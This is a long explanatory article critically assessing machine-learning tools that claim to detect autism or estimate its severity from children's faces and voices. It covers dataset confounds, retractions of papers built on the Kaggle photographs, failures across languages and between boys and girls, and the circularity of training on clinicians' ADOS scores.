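Alam, Elsheikh and colleagues (2024), in *Innovative Strategies for Early Autism Diagnosis*, trained three networks on the Kaggle photographs. The networks were between 92 and 95 per cent accurate on test photographs from the same collection. When the researchers added photographs from a second collection to the test, average accuracy fell to between 68 and 73.5 per cent.

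This average appears to give the two collections equal weight. If so, the networks were only 44 to 53 per cent accurate on the second collection, about as good as guessing, and what they had learned from the Kaggle photographs did not help them with new ones. One network, for example, scored 94 per cent on the Kaggle photographs and 73.5 per cent on average, which implies 53 per cent on the second collection.

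Alam and colleagues trained the networks further on the second collection and raised average accuracy to as much as 80 per cent. But that collection has a similar flaw, because its pictures of autistic children come from YouTube videos of repetitive movements or from videos by therapists and specialist institutions, while its pictures of other children come from videos of kindergarten activities. It also has 1,168 pictures of 296 children, so the same child may appear in both the training and the test data.

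A face dataset can be flawed even with better consent and diagnosis. *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children* uses photographs of children from an autism rehabilitation centre in China, with their families' consent. The comparison photographs came from kindergartens and elementary schools, so a network could learn differences between the centre and the schools instead of signs of autism.

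### Retractions and continued use

Kaggle had removed the original photographs by May 2022, but Piosenka uploaded them to Google Drive and other users posted copies. In 2025 the publisher Springer Nature began investigating two papers that had used the photographs. It then searched its publications and decided to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters, and to remove all but one of them from its website, leaving only the retraction notices and basic details such as the titles.

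The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited a version of the dataset, 25 of them in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). By March 2026 Springer Nature had nearly finished its retractions and the IEEE had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). Other publishers had also retracted papers, but dozens remained available without a warning.

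One of the retracted papers, a *PLOS One* article listed in *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), was presented as a study of whether deep learning could detect emotions in autistic children. The photographs come with no record of what the children felt, so no one could have used them to answer that question, even if every diagnosis had been correct.

Researchers are still using the pictures. In June 2026, *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health* (Kaur, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reported 96.2 per cent accuracy on 200 test photographs from a Kaggle copy. That would be 192.4 correct answers, so the figure cannot be a simple count of correct photographs. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs testing on data from other sources. Their article appeared in *Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience*, which had retracted another article about diagnosing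 autism from children's faces in 2023 (*A Retraction of the Original Research Article Deep learning for autism diagnosis*).

### Checks for readers

Readers can find many of these problems without knowing how a model works. The description of the participants and recordings is often more useful for this than the description of the neural network.

| Check | What to look for | French recordings | Kaggle photographs |
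|---|---|---|---|
| Same room | The same places and equipment for both groups | No, schools and clinics | No, many unknown places and cameras |
| Same source | Both groups recruited or collected in the same way | No, pupils and patients | No, autism websites and general searches |
| Separate people | Nobody in both the training data and the test data | Yes | Impossible to confirm without identities |
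| Silence or background | A score near chance when the person is removed | No, 41% where guessing gives 25% | Researchers could test this by masking the children |
| Known diagnosis | Clinical assessment, with other conditions kept separate | Yes for the four-class task, but "atypical" mixes conditions | No |

The French recordings pass the check for separate people but fail the checks for room and source. A model tested on new children can still recognise a classroom if the researchers recorded those children in similar classrooms.

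The background check is most useful when researchers compare its result with the full model's score. *Is It PTSD or the Production?* (2026) does this for software that detects post-traumatic stress disorder from video. The videos of people with the disorder came from two series about veterans, while the comparison videos came from the magazines *GQ* and *WIRED*. A model still reached an AUC of 0.945 when the person was removed from the picture, and a model that analysed faces did no better. Giving all the videos the same resolution and compression did not change the background score, so the useful clues were probably in the setting and framing.

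The background score fell to 0.681 on a stricter test. Adding the face improved results on unseen sources by 0.032, which suggests that faces contained a little extra information. Comparing the original face model only with guessing would have greatly overstated how much it had learned from faces.

Researchers can sometimes correct for differences between groups after collecting the data. Gong, Gong and colleagues (2016), in *Towards an Automated Screening Tool for Developmental Speech and Language Impairments*, used two collections of children retelling a story. They estimated how age, sex and collection affected typical children's speech and pauses, then subtracted these effects from every child's measurements. For example, if typical seven-year-olds paused for 0.5 seconds on average, a seven-year-old who paused for 0.7 seconds would get a value of 0.2. In the larger collection, eight of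 the 13 measurements varied with age before this correction, and none did so significantly afterwards.

Gong and colleagues criticise the 2013 baseline and the winning entry for not adjusting for age and sex. They also object that UAR does not show the results for each class. A UAR of 90.7 per cent could mean that the model recognised 90.7 per cent of each class, or every typical recording but only 81.4 per cent of the atypical ones.

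The same correction would not work for the difference between schools and clinics in the French recordings. Gong and colleagues had typical children in both collections, so they could see how the collections differed apart from any impairment. The typical French children were recorded only in schools and the clinical groups only in clinics, so subtracting the effect of location would also remove any real difference between typical and atypical speech. To separate the two, researchers would have to record some typical children in the clinics or some patients in the schools.

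## Do voice models work on new tasks and languages?

Recording everyone in the same room would remove the main flaw in the French challenge data, but a voice model could still fail elsewhere because the vocal differences it relies on may be small or appear only in one task or language.

### Average differences and overlap

*Towards a cumulative science of vocal markers of autism* (Fusaroli, Grossman and colleagues, 2021) compared 77 autistic and 72 non-autistic children and adolescents who spoke Danish or US English. They retold stories or described short videos, which gave 1,074 recordings. The table shows the differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). A positive value means the autistic group scored higher.

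| Measure | Earlier studies, pooled | Danish | US English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pitch | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Pitch variability | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Length of pauses | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Number of pauses | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Speech rate | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.11 |

Autistic speakers had a higher pitch and longer pauses than non-autistic speakers in both languages, although the Danish pitch difference is small enough to be due to chance. Their pitch also varied more, but only in Danish. They paused slightly less often than non-autistic speakers, whereas earlier studies had found more pauses in autistic speech.

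For the Danish and English figures, the researchers started from the assumption that any differences are small. When they started from the results of earlier studies instead, the pitch differences rose to 0.27 in Danish and 0.43 in English. They also tested 26 other measures, mostly of voice quality. Only three, including creakiness, differed in the same direction in both languages, and none of these differences exceeded 0.15. The researchers doubt that a single "autistic voice" exists.

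Cohen's d can be converted into the accuracy of a classifier that uses one feature. Suppose the feature follows a bell curve of the same width in two groups of equal size. The best cut-off is then halfway between the averages, and:

Accuracy = Φ(d/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d of 0.5 is larger than any Danish or English difference in the table. At that d, Φ(0.25) is 0.599, so the classifier would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss, and the two curves would overlap by about 80 per cent. The English pitch difference of 0.36 gives an accuracy of 57 per cent, and the Danish pitch difference gives 52 per cent. An accuracy of 90 per cent requires a d of about 2.6.

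A model can do better by combining features. If the features are independent, their combined d is the square root of the sum of their squared d values, so 26 features with a d of 0.5 each would reach 90 per cent accuracy. But voice features overlap. A child with a high average pitch usually has a high 80th percentile of pitch too, so the second measurement adds little. The model must also learn from a small number of speakers how much weight to give each feature.

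### A new task, then a new language

Several members of the same team then used many of these recordings to test how well a trained model works in new conditions. They chose a published method with a reported accuracy of 88 per cent, a support vector machine that uses eGeMAPS features, and trained it on their own data after removing background noise and echo.

The source data covered 74 autistic and 58 non-autistic participants, but the researchers left out the girls because there were very few of them and early tests suggested that the models worked poorly on female voices. The researchers trained one model on Danish boys describing videos, another on Danish boys retelling stories and a third on American boys retelling stories.

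| What was new in the test | What stayed the same | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The children | Study, task and language | 0.59 to 0.89 |
| The task | Children, language and recording conditions | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| The children, language and study | Type of task | 0.40 and 0.45 |

In some of the cross-language results, the model classified every autistic participant as non-autistic. The F1 for the autistic class alone would then be zero, so the reported scores are presumably averages over both classes. Guessing would give an average of about 0.5. If so, the models did slightly better than guessing on a new task and slightly worse in a new language.

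The result for the new task is more surprising, because the models had trained on recordings of the same children from the same day, and describing a video is not very different from retelling a story. The researchers suspect the models had learned patterns specific to the training task.

Language may not have been the only cause of the cross-language failure. The Danish and American recordings came from separate studies, which may have used different equipment. The Americans were also somewhat older and more varied in age, but restricting the comparison to boys of similar age made no real difference. A clinic that bought such a model would probably face several of these differences at once.

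Some of the spread in the first row may be chance, because the smallest test set had only 18 participants. A model with a true accuracy of 75 per cent would score between about 55 and 95 per cent in most tests on 18 people. One good result on a group this small is therefore weak evidence that the model will do as well on the next group.

Performance can also seem to vary between parts of a single assessment. Chowdhury and Romero trained separate models on each of 14 ADOS-2 tasks, using five measures of pitch, loudness and speech rate. With the Praat measurements, the cartoon-task model correctly identified 77 per cent of autistic adolescents and 18 per cent of non-autistic ones, so it labelled most of both groups autistic. The joint-play model correctly identified 25 and 63 per cent, labelling most of both groups non-autistic.

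Averaged over the two groups, recall was between 39 and 56 per cent in every task with either speech program, so the models were close to guessing. The paper reports an F1 of 0.86 for autistic participants in the cartoon task, but that score depends on a precision of 100 per cent, which is an artefact of the test. The researchers tested one adolescent at a time, so every utterance in a test had the same correct label. When that adolescent was autistic, the model had no non-autistic utterances to mislabel, so its precision was perfect if it labelled even one utterance autistic.

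### Finnish, French and Slovak

Kakouros and Myllylä trained models on conversations in three languages. They tested each model on new speakers of the same language, then trained on two languages and tested on the third. They also trained a model on all three. It helps to compare the results with those from always guessing "autistic".

In the Finnish data, 1,323 of 1,572 utterances come from autistic speakers. The rule is right for all of these and wrong for the other 249:

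- Accuracy = 1,323 / 1,572 = 84%.
- Precision is also 84%, and recall is 100%.
- F1 = 2 × 0.84 × 1 / (0.84 + 1) = 0.91.

The Finnish model had an accuracy of 84 per cent and an F1 of 0.88, so it did no better than the rule on either measure. The next table gives the same comparison for all the tests.

| Test | Model's accuracy | Rule's accuracy | Model's F1 | Rule's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish, trained on Finnish | 84% | 84% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
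| French, trained on French | 68% | 57% | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Slovak, trained on Slovak | 63% | 56% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| All three, trained on all three | 61% | 62% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Finnish, trained on the other two | 68% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| French, trained on the other two | 28% | 57% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Slovak, trained on the other two | 56% | 56% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

This comparison is valid only if the scores are percentages of utterances. If they were percentages of speakers, the Finnish rule would be only 50 per cent accurate, because each group had six speakers. Kakouros and Myllylä describe their tests as "speaker-level", but this refers to how they kept training and test speakers apart. The French score of 28 per cent must be a percentage of utterances, because there were nine French speakers, and getting two or three of them right would give 22 or 33 per cent.

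The model never had a higher F1 than the rule, and it had higher accuracy only in French and Slovak, when trained and tested on the same language. It may still have learned something in the other cases, because the researchers gave extra weight to the smaller class in training, which can lower accuracy while improving recognition of non-autistic speech. Unweighted average recall (UAR) would be a fairer measure, since the rule would always score 50 per cent.

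In the tests on an unseen language, UAR estimated from accuracy and F1 is about 51 per cent for Slovak, 65 per cent for Finnish and 25 per cent for French. The model labelled nearly every Slovak utterance autistic. In French, it recognised fewer than half of the autistic utterances and labelled about 95 per cent of the non-autistic ones autistic.

Such a low score means that the pattern the model had learned from Finnish and Slovak was reversed in the French data. Reversing every answer would have given 72 per cent accuracy, but researchers would need French speakers with known diagnoses to know that they should do this. The French data include only three non-autistic children, so something unusual about their voices or their recording could explain the reversal.

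The autistic and non-autistic children in the Finnish and French groups also spoke in different settings. The autistic children were attending social skills groups at a hospital or speech therapy clinic, while the non-autistic children took part in discussions arranged for the research. Kakouros and Myllylä noticed that the Finnish autistic boys spoke more expressively, perhaps because they knew the clinician. All the children were aged 11 to 13, when some boys' voices break. With six boys in a group, one or two broken voices could noticeably change the group's average pitch.

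The Slovak recordings are better evidence because all 66 children whose speech the researchers analysed did the same map task with the same adult, and the two groups produced similar amounts of speech. The model was 63 per cent accurate on new Slovak children, not far above the 60 per cent that a single feature with a Cohen's d of 0.5 would give in groups of equal size.

Pitch was among the most useful features in all three languages. The other useful features differed. Voice quality was important in Finnish, the overall shape of the spectrum in Slovak, and loudness and the higher formants in French. A model trained on two of the languages would therefore give weight to some cues that mattered less in the third.

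### More positive findings

Lau, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of speech prosodic differences in autism*, report much better results for rhythm. They asked English and Cantonese speakers to tell the story of a wordless picture book about a boy looking for his frog. They analysed 20 utterances per person from 33 autistic and 33 non-autistic English speakers, and from 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic Cantonese speakers.

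To measure rhythm, the researchers tracked how the sound's strength rises and falls over an utterance, roughly in time with its syllables. This gave 8,640 numbers per person. For intonation, they took 20 pitch values from each utterance, or 400 per person. They compressed each set into fewer combined features, trained support vector machines on these, and tested the models on people left out of training.

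| Speakers | AUC for rhythm | AUC for intonation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.900 | 0.695 |
| Cantonese | 0.962 | 0.620 (not significant) |
| Both languages together | 0.886 | 0.559 (not significant) |

These results are compatible with the small or absent differences in speech rate, because rhythm can vary while rate stays the same. One person may produce four evenly spaced syllables every second, while another averages four per second but speaks in bursts separated by gaps. Rhythm features can distinguish these speakers even though their speech rates are the same.

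The intonation result may reflect a difference between the languages. Cantonese uses pitch to distinguish words, so "ji" means "to cure" at a high pitch and "two" at a low one. Lau and colleagues suggest that constant practice with pitch may reduce differences in autistic people's intonation.

The speakers' sex is another possible explanation. Among the English speakers, 29 of the 33 autistic participants were male, compared with 15 of the 33 non-autistic participants. Labelling every male autistic and every female non-autistic would be correct for 47 of the 66 people (71 per cent), while the English intonation model was 68 per cent accurate. The autistic and non-autistic Cantonese groups had similar sex ratios, so sex would have been little help in telling them apart. Lau and colleagues checked for effects of age and sex and found no sign that either explained their results, but groups with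 equal proportions of men and women would provide a more convincing test.

The combined result for rhythm is also weaker evidence of a pattern shared by both languages than it appears. The model was trained on speakers of both languages and tested on other speakers of both, so it could have learned one pattern for English and another for Cantonese. The researchers never trained it on one language and tested it on the other. The Cantonese accuracy of 88 per cent is based on 48 people, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. Echo could also have affected the scores, because it fills the gaps between syllables and so changes the measured rhythm. Testing the model on new recordings from other places would show whether it still scores as highly.

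*Can Natural Speech Prosody Distinguish Autism Spectrum Disorders?* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of storytelling, conversation and play. Autistic people had a higher average pitch (by 0.35 standard deviations) and a wider pitch range (by 0.67), but the groups did not differ reliably in speech rate or length of utterance. By the formula above, even pitch range would classify only 63 per cent of people correctly.

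The 18 machine learning studies in the review did better, with an average sensitivity of 75.5 per cent and specificity of 80.3 per cent. Among 100 autistic and 100 non-autistic people, a model with these averages would identify about 76 of the autistic people and wrongly flag about 20 of the non-autistic people. The review covered only autistic people with typical nonverbal intelligence. Ma and colleagues warn that some studies contributed several results, so the same participants may count more than once.

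These averages are compatible with the failures on new languages because they mostly describe how models perform on new people from the same study. The Danish and American models also reached F1 scores as high as 0.89 on that kind of test. Ma and colleagues note that researchers have made no general attempt to replicate machine learning findings across studies. *Use of Automation Technologies and Data Mining in Speech Recognition for Autism* (Mao and Zhu, 2026) also reports that few studies test a model on an outside dataset chosen in advance, and that performance often drops when the language, age, task or recording conditions change.

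Models that analyse words can also fail on new speakers because of transcription errors. Mao and Zhu describe a study of classroom conversations in which the speech recogniser Whisper typically got about 5 per cent of words wrong for children with mild autism but 23 per cent for those with moderate autism. A model that relied on these transcripts would have the least accurate data for the children with more marked autism. If it counted odd wording as a sign of autism, it could also mistake transcription errors for the child's own speech.

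Researchers have proposed several remedies. Kakouros and Myllylä tried pooling data, but their combined model was no more accurate than the rule. The Danish-American team suggests training a separate model for each language and giving more weight to the models whose training data most resemble the new speaker. In *The Noor Project*, Al Futaisi, Schuller and colleagues (2025) instead adapted pretrained networks with two small collections of children's speech. According to Mao and Zhu, this worked with as little as 30 minutes of labelled speech. If that holds for other languages, developers could adapt a model to each one with little labelled speech, though they would still have to test it on new speakers of that language.

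### Girls

Researchers have trained most voice models mainly on boys' speech. Only seven of the 77 autistic participants in the study by Fusaroli and colleagues were girls, too few to show whether the differences between autistic and non-autistic boys' voices also appear in girls.

*Sex differences in the temporal dynamics of autistic children's natural conversations* (Cho, Cola and colleagues, 2023) included more girls. The researchers recorded 29 autistic boys, 16 autistic girls and 47 non-autistic children as each spent five minutes getting to know a young adult. The adults did not know which children were autistic. After adjusting for age, the researchers found that autistic boys spoke more slowly than non-autistic children, took longer to reply and interrupted less. Autistic girls spoke about as fast as non-autistic children and used about as many words. They also talked for longer at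 a stretch than any other group.

A model that learned from boys to associate slow speech and late replies with autism would therefore probably miss many autistic girls. The girls in this study did not have milder autism than the boys, since their ADOS-2 scores were similar and their parents reported slightly more autistic traits than the boys' parents did. *An Acoustic Characterization of Prosodic Differences in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, which analysed the same English storytelling recordings as Lau and colleagues, also found that the autistic group's slower speech seemed to come mainly from the males.

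Different voice features may be useful for women than for men. In Gibson and colleagues' recordings of emotional speech, autistic men had a higher average pitch and longer utterances than non-autistic men. Autistic women instead varied their loudness less than non-autistic women, and their speech had less energy at high frequencies. The study had too few speakers to draw conclusions about women in general, but the result is a lead for further research.

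Adding more diagnosed girls to the training data would help but not fully solve the problem. Cho and colleagues note that clinicians often diagnose autistic girls late or miss them. Girls whose speech seems typical at first may be especially likely to be missed, so they would be absent from the autistic group, and a few might end up in the comparison group. A model trained on such data would learn to classify their way of speaking as non-autistic.

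### Other developmental conditions

Many children referred for an autism assessment have a language disorder, hearing loss or another condition that affects speech, so clinicians rarely have to distinguish an autistic child from one with no difficulties. *Voice acoustics allow classifying autism spectrum disorder with high accuracy* (Briend, David and colleagues, 2023) tested a model on some such children. French-speaking children aged 6 to 12 repeated invented words, which limited how much conversation and vocabulary affected their voices.

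The model was 91 per cent accurate at separating autistic from typically developing children. The researchers then added children with developmental language disorder and children with cochlear implants, which give people with severe hearing loss a sense of sound.

| Group | Children | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 29 | 86% |
| Typically developing | 20 | 94% |
| Cochlear implants | 20 | 86% |
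| Developmental language disorder | 15 | 68% |

The model wrongly classified nearly a third of the children with language disorder as autistic. That is better than guessing, but these children are among those a clinician would most want help with. The model would probably also be less accurate in ordinary use, because the researchers excluded 24 of the original 108 children, some for poor recordings and others for unusual voice measurements or very poor repetition. A clinic would still have to assess such children.

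The final autistic group contained no girls, while half of the typically developing children were girls. Calling every boy autistic and every girl typically developing would have been right for 39 of the 49 children, or 80 per cent. Sex probably doesn't explain the whole result, because one of the model's two main features, the frequency of the lowest formant, was almost identical in typically developing boys and girls. The other, shimmer, is the variation in loudness from one vocal cycle to the next, and it was higher in the autistic children. Briend and colleagues cite a study of Mandarin-speaking children that found the opposite, so shimmer may not be a reliable cue in other languages.

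Infants with conditions other than autism can also make unusual sounds. *Automatic vocalisation-based detection of fragile X syndrome and Rett syndrome* describes software that distinguished infants with these two genetic conditions from typically developing infants at 6 to 12 months old, before clinical signs appeared. A model trained only on autistic and typical infants would have no category for such a child and might classify the child as autistic because of the unusual sounds.

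*Voice as a Biomarker of Pediatric Health* found 21 studies that used children's voices to classify developmental conditions, most of them on autism. Luo and colleagues advise using voice measurements alongside other evidence, not as a diagnosis on their own. Briend and colleagues recommend that future studies include children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, severe anxiety or motor problems, whom clinicians often see.

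## Scoring autistic traits from a recorded conversation

For the many children who already have an autism diagnosis, clinicians may want to know how marked the social difficulties are and whether they are changing, rather than get another yes-or-no answer. Researchers often train software for this on ADOS sessions, because each session provides a long recording of conversation and play and a score from a trained observer. The recording also includes the observer's voice, which contains information about the score.

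### The psychologist's voice

Bone, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *Acoustic-Prosodic and Turn-Taking Features in Interactions with Children with Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, analysed sessions with 95 autistic children and 81 children with other developmental disorders. A conference abstract on this work, *Objective Acoustic-Prosodic and Turn-Taking Measures in Interactions with Children with Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, adds that the groups had similar ages and IQs. All the children took Module 3, which is for children who speak fluently. Comparing these two groups is closer to the problem clinicians face than comparing autistic children with typically developing children.

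The researchers aligned a transcript with the recording, then measured how pitch moved within syllables and over longer phrases. They also measured speech rate, turn-taking, and how closely pitch, volume and duration varied together. Children with higher severity scores spoke less, more slowly and with more pauses, and their pitch was less coordinated with their volume and timing.

The most robust finding was that the intonation of both the child and the psychologist varied more when the child's severity was higher. The psychologist's speech predicted the child's severity as well as the child's did. In the group's earlier study of 28 autistic children, published in 2014, the psychologist's speech was the better predictor.

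One explanation is that the psychologist adapts to the child. If a boy answers in single words, she may use livelier intonation to draw him out. *Non-autistic persons modulate their speech rhythm while talking to autistic individuals* supports this explanation. The researchers measured three speech rhythms, and the slowest, called prosodic rhythm, was weaker in non-autistic questioners when they talked to autistic people. The weaker it was in the person answering, the weaker it was in the questioner. Bone and colleagues found more variation rather than a weaker rhythm, but the two studies used different measures, and in both, the two speakers changed in the same direction.

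Another explanation is that the model picks up the psychologist's opinion. She may have read the child's referral, and she starts to form a view as soon as they begin talking. If she speaks more encouragingly to children she expects to score high, her tone predicts the score because both come from the same judgement. If she mistook a girl's shyness for autism, her tone and the score she gave would both reflect that mistake, and a model that had learned from her tone would seem to have assessed the girl correctly.

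The sessions also came from two sites. If the psychologist at one of them saw more children with high scores, a model could do well just by recognising her voice. Researchers can rule this out by testing the model on psychologists who do not appear in the training data.

Researchers could separate adaptation from opinion by having the child talk to someone who doesn't know the child's history and doesn't score the session. If that person's speech still predicted a clinician's score from another day, adaptation would be the more likely explanation. *Automated extraction of speech and turn-taking parameters in autism* partly follows this design with adults, using natural conversations that were not part of the adults' diagnostic assessment.

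### ASDSpeech

ASDSpeech, the Israeli program that estimates ADOS-2 scores, uses only the child's voice. According to The Transmitter, the researchers marked the children's vocal sounds by hand because software could not identify them reliably enough in messy real-world recordings. The training recordings came from children aged one to seven. The clinician still has some influence, because what a child says depends partly on the clinician's questions.

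The program uses 49 speech features. An earlier system from the same group, which Eni, Dinstein and Zigel (2023), in *Comparing hand-crafted features to spectrograms for autism severity estimation*, describe in detail, also has 49 and works as follows:

1. Software divides the child's marked speech into separate vocal sounds, including cries and screams, and discards very short ones. A minimum length of 200 milliseconds usually worked best.
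2. It takes ten consecutive sounds and calculates the features. Ten describe pitch, ten describe formants, eight describe energy and eight describe spectral slope. The other 13 cover such things as jitter, duration and the number of sounds.
3. It repeats this for 100 randomly chosen groups of ten sounds, which gives a table of 100 rows and 49 columns.
4. A neural network turns the table into an estimate of the ADOS-2 total.
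5. The software repeats the procedure with new random groups and averages five estimates.

The system's estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the clinicians' scores, which rose to 0.66 when the researchers averaged them with estimates from networks trained on spectrograms. This does not show that the system could rank autistic children by severity, because nearly a quarter of the 127 children were not autistic. Their average score was 2.3, compared with 15.4 for the autistic children, and this gap accounts for about 52 per cent of the variation in scores. A program that could only tell the two groups apart, and gave every child their group's average, would reach a correlation of about 0.72 (the square root of 0.52).

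The study reports a normalised error of 0.24 for the combined system. Total scores can only run from 0 to 30, so if the researchers divided the error by the range of the scores, as is common, the typical error was at most 7.2 points. A correlation of 0.66 implies that it was at least about 5.6 points. Predicting the average score for every child would produce a typical error of about 7.5 points, so the system may have been only slightly better than that.

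All the children in the ASDSpeech study were autistic, which makes it a better test of whether software can estimate severity. Its test set had only 61 children, so the correlations of 0.544 and 0.605 have wide 95 per cent confidence intervals, roughly 0.34 to 0.70 and 0.42 to 0.74. The difference between the two assessments could easily be due to chance.

To get a rough idea of the program's error in points, suppose the children's scores varied as much as those of the autistic children in the 2023 study, which had a standard deviation of 5.83. The smallest typical error possible with a correlation of r is then:

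Error = 5.83 × √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.605 corresponds to an error of 4.6 points, and a correlation of 0.544 to an error of 4.9 points. Giving every child the average score would produce an error of 5.8 points. If the program estimated a child's total at 15, the clinician's total would be between about 10 and 20 roughly two times out of three.

Reported results have become weaker as samples have grown. *Objective measurement of vocalizations in the assessment of autism spectrum disorder* (Moffitt, 2022) describes a study of 72 Hebrew-speaking children in which a network accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in ADOS totals. The correlation of 0.66 in the 2023 study corresponds to 44 per cent of the variation, and the ASDSpeech correlations correspond to 30 and 37 per cent. Part of the last drop is expected, because scores vary less in a group made up only of autistic children. The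 small early study may also have overestimated how well the method works.

The Transmitter reports that ASDSpeech's accuracy did not differ significantly between boys and girls or between ages. However, only 47 of the 197 children were girls. If the test group had the same proportion, it included about 15 girls, and a correlation of 0.6 among them would be compatible with a true value from 0.13 to 0.85. The program could therefore be considerably less accurate for girls even though the study found no significant difference.

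ASDSpeech estimated social scores much better than scores for restricted and repetitive behaviour. This is plausible because a voice recording contains little evidence of hand-flapping or an unusual interest in a toy's wheels. The researchers argue that the program is robust because they used a wall-mounted microphone in a busy medical centre. Their results show that it can work in noise, but it was trained and tested in similar noise, so a different room could still reduce its accuracy. All the children spoke Hebrew, and nobody has yet shown that the program works in another language.

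### An early attempt with 14 children

In *Automatic Classification of Autistic Child Vocalisations* (2017), Baird, Amiriparian and colleagues used 803 utterances by 12 boys and two girls aged four to ten, taken from an early part of the DE-ENIGMA robot sessions. They labelled the utterances using the Social Responsiveness Scale, on which a parent or teacher rates 65 statements about the child. They divided the scores into mild, moderate and severe, and trained models to assign each utterance to one of these classes.

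The researchers reported test results for 24 combinations of features and settings. Unweighted average recall (UAR) ranged from 54.3 to 73.7 per cent, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. The combination that did best on the development data, with 77.8 per cent, reached only 58.3 per cent on the test data. If the researchers had used the development data to choose a single model, as someone building a product would have to, they would have reported 58.3 per cent.

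The small number of children makes even that figure hard to interpret. All of a child's utterances carry the same severity label. The test data contained 28 "mild" utterances, 21 "moderate" and 194 "severe". The paper does not report whether the same children appeared in training and testing. If they did, a model could succeed by recognising each child's voice. Otherwise, the few "mild" children had to be divided among three sets of data, and the 28 test utterances may have come from one child. A third of the UAR would then depend on whether the model classified that child correctly.

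A study this small can't show how severity affects autistic children's voices, because with one or two children in a severity class, it can't separate the effect of severity from everything else about those children. It can still show that the recordings are usable and help in choosing methods for a larger study. The researchers planned to repeat the analysis with more children.

### Circularity

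A model trained on ADOS scores learns to reproduce clinicians' judgements, including their errors. *Digitally assisted diagnostics of autism spectrum disorder* notes that the quality of behavioural observation depends on the examiner's expertise, attention and memory, and that unconscious bias about gender or social class may also affect it. Software always gives the same answer for the same recording, unlike an examiner whose attention lapses. But if clinicians tend to give girls lower scores than boys for the same behaviour, the software can learn to do so too.

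The test's cut-offs also introduce errors. *Analysis of Race and Sex Bias in the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* reports that in one large clinic, 29 per cent of the children whom clinicians did not diagnose with autism scored in the autistic range.

Comparing a model's scores with a clinician's cannot show that the model is better than the clinician, because every disagreement counts as the model's error. Suppose a boy's usual behaviour would give him a total of 12, but he has slept badly and the clinician gives him 16. A model that estimates 12 would be counted as four points off, even though it describes his usual behaviour better than a model that estimates 16, which would be counted as correct.

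Errors in the clinician's scores can also make a model look worse than it is. If those errors have nothing to do with the model's errors, then:

Correlation with the scores = correlation with the underlying trait × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between children rather than from the examiner or the day. If it were 0.8, a model that measured the trait perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.89 with the scores. ASDSpeech's correlation of 0.605 with the scores would then correspond to a correlation of 0.68 with the trait.

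The errors are probably not independent, though, because the recording and the score usually come from the same session. If the boy's bad night made him quiet, the program would measure the same quietness that led the clinician to score him higher. Such shared errors raise the correlation without making the program better at measuring lasting traits.

Similar problems affect yes-or-no models. *Interpersonal synchrony across vocal and lexical modalities in interactions involving children* examined how closely children and clinicians matched each other's speech in two ADOS tasks with 165 children. *Automated extraction of speech and turn-taking parameters in autism* warns that taking both the labels and the speech from the ADOS may inflate accuracy. The problem is even clearer in Hu and colleagues' study of speech patterns, where the labels are clinicians' ratings of how the participants spoke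 in the recorded sessions. High agreement shows that software can reproduce those ratings, which could make scoring more consistent, but it doesn't show that the ratings are right.

To show that a program is more accurate than the ADOS, researchers need a standard that does not depend on a single ADOS session. For instance, several experienced clinicians could follow a child for years and agree on a judgement without seeing the program's estimates. For a severity score, researchers could compare how well the program and the ADOS each predict a later outcome that matters to the child.

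### Evidence for clinical use

A clinic would first need to know whether the program gives similar answers when a child's traits have not changed. Researchers could record the same children twice within a week or two, with different clinicians and in different rooms. If a child's estimate rose from 10 to 17, the change would reflect the day, the room or the clinician. ASDSpeech's two assessments were too far apart to test this, because a young child can change a great deal in a year.

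A program meant to track treatment must also detect real change. *Quantification of speech and synchrony in the conversation of adults with autism* points out that the ADOS was not originally designed for repeated use or for measuring change, so it is a doubtful standard for this purpose. Good correlations at two separate assessments also do not show that a program can detect change. In the invented example below, the program's estimates correlate perfectly with the clinician's scores both times, but the estimates are the same at both assessments.

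| Child | Clinician's first score | Clinician's second score | Program's estimate, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| B | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| C | 20 | 16 | 19 |

Child A's score rose by four points and Child C's fell by four, and the program missed both changes. Researchers should therefore compare the change in a child's estimate with the change in the child's behaviour. If the program's errors at the two assessments were unrelated and averaged 4.6 points, the error in the estimated change would be about 6.5 points (4.6 × √2), too large to detect a three-point improvement in one child. Errors that stayed the same at both assessments would cancel out, which is another reason to make repeat recordings.

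Families and schools may care more about what support a child will need later than about today's ADOS score. *Prosodic signatures of ASD severity and developmental delay in preschoolers* (Godel, 2023) reports that among children who had not yet learned to speak, some measures of prosody were linked to how the children were doing a year later. This is more useful evidence than agreement with a same-day score. Before relying on these measures, a clinic would want to know whether they improve on a prediction from the child's age, language and general ability, which clinicians already assess.

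Routine use would also require software that can find the child's voice automatically. Ilan Dinstein, who co-led the ASDSpeech study, told The Transmitter that nine clinical sites in Israel record about 800 new cases a year. At 40 minutes each, that is more than 500 hours of audio, far too much to mark by hand as the team did for the study. Godel used automatic speaker separation, but ASDSpeech's published results apply only to recordings marked by people. Automatic marking would put some of the clinician's speech in the child's data, so the developers would need to test the whole system again.

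## Screening children from video, tablets and questionnaires

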